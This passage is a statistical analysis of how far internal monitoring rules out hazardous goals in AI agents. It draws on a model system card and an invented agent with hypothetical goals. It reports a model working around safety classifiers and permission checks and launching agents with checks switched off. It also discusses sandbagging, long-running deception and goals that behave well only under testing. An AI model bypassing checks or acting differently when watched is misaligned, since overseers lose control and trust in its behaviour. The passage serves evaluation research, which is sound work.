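The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic monitored the model's work inside the company and found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic did find the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks and, more rarely, starting other agents with such checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored *completions* (single responses by the model).

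The card's executive summary gives this percentage but not the number of completions. Anthropic must have monitored more than 10,000, because there was at least one such case and these cases made up less than one in 10,000 completions. With no malicious actions in 10,000 independent completions, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of such actions is 0.03%.

This would exclude a goal that leads the model to act maliciously in at least 1% of all completions. The conclusion would hold even with an imperfect monitor, as long as it detected at least 3% of such actions, because 0.03% divided by 0.03 is 1%. However, the monitor may miss subtler behaviour. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

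Long-running deception should be counted by session rather than by completion, since one deception may extend over a whole working session. If each session had 100 completions, 10,000 completions would be only 100 sessions, and the upper bound would be 3% of sessions. That bound would exclude a goal that predicts deception in at least 5% of sessions but not one that predicts it in 1%.

The result is much weaker evidence against the equivalents of goals B and C. A model with goal B would be expected to commit violations when a forbidden step would help finish the task, and most completions may offer no such opportunity. If only one in 1,000 did, 10,000 completions would contain about ten opportunities. Even if the model committed no violations in those ten, the test would not rule out a violation rate as high as 26% on such opportunities. The model did commit such violations, since Anthropic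 found that its workarounds were aimed at completing the user's task. A developer who put "sometimes bypasses permission checks to finish a task" on the hazard list, with no minimum rate, could not clear this model.

Goal C predicts good behaviour under monitoring, so these completions are evidence against it only if the model did not expect Anthropic to be watching. The completions came from real work, so they are evidence against Goal D unless the model treated internal use as a trial before release.

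### The verdict on the invented agent

Suppose the developer of the invented agent published a plan that listed B, C and D as the hazardous goals, and made 300 runs in each condition without a violation. B and C would have p-values far below 0.001. The claim that no hazardous goal remains would still fail, because D predicts no violations, just as A does, and so has a p-value of 1.

If the agent has goal A, the test has failed to clear a harmless agent. This is not a statistical error, because the claim was that no hazardous goal fits the evidence, and goal D fits it.

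The developer might look for outside evidence against D. OpenAI reports in *How we measure alignment* that models which often "metagame", or reason about how someone is evaluating them, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what D predicts. But the finding concerns other models and one kind of behaviour, so it makes D somewhat less plausible for this agent but doesn't rule it out.

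A clean random sample of 59 runs from a limited release would exclude D for that release. The developer could then make the no-hazard claim about the release, still with at most a 5% chance of false clearance, because the additional test needs no correction. The plan would have to include this step from the start.

Without that sample, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that the agent oversteps in fewer than 1% of runs in M and fewer than 1% in U. If this claim is false, the chance of making it is at most 5%, by the same intersection–union argument. The claim is false if either rate is at least 0.01, and the chance of 300 clean runs at such a rate is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. These rates rule out goals B and C but not goal D, and an agent with goal D would overstep in at least 5% of deployed runs.
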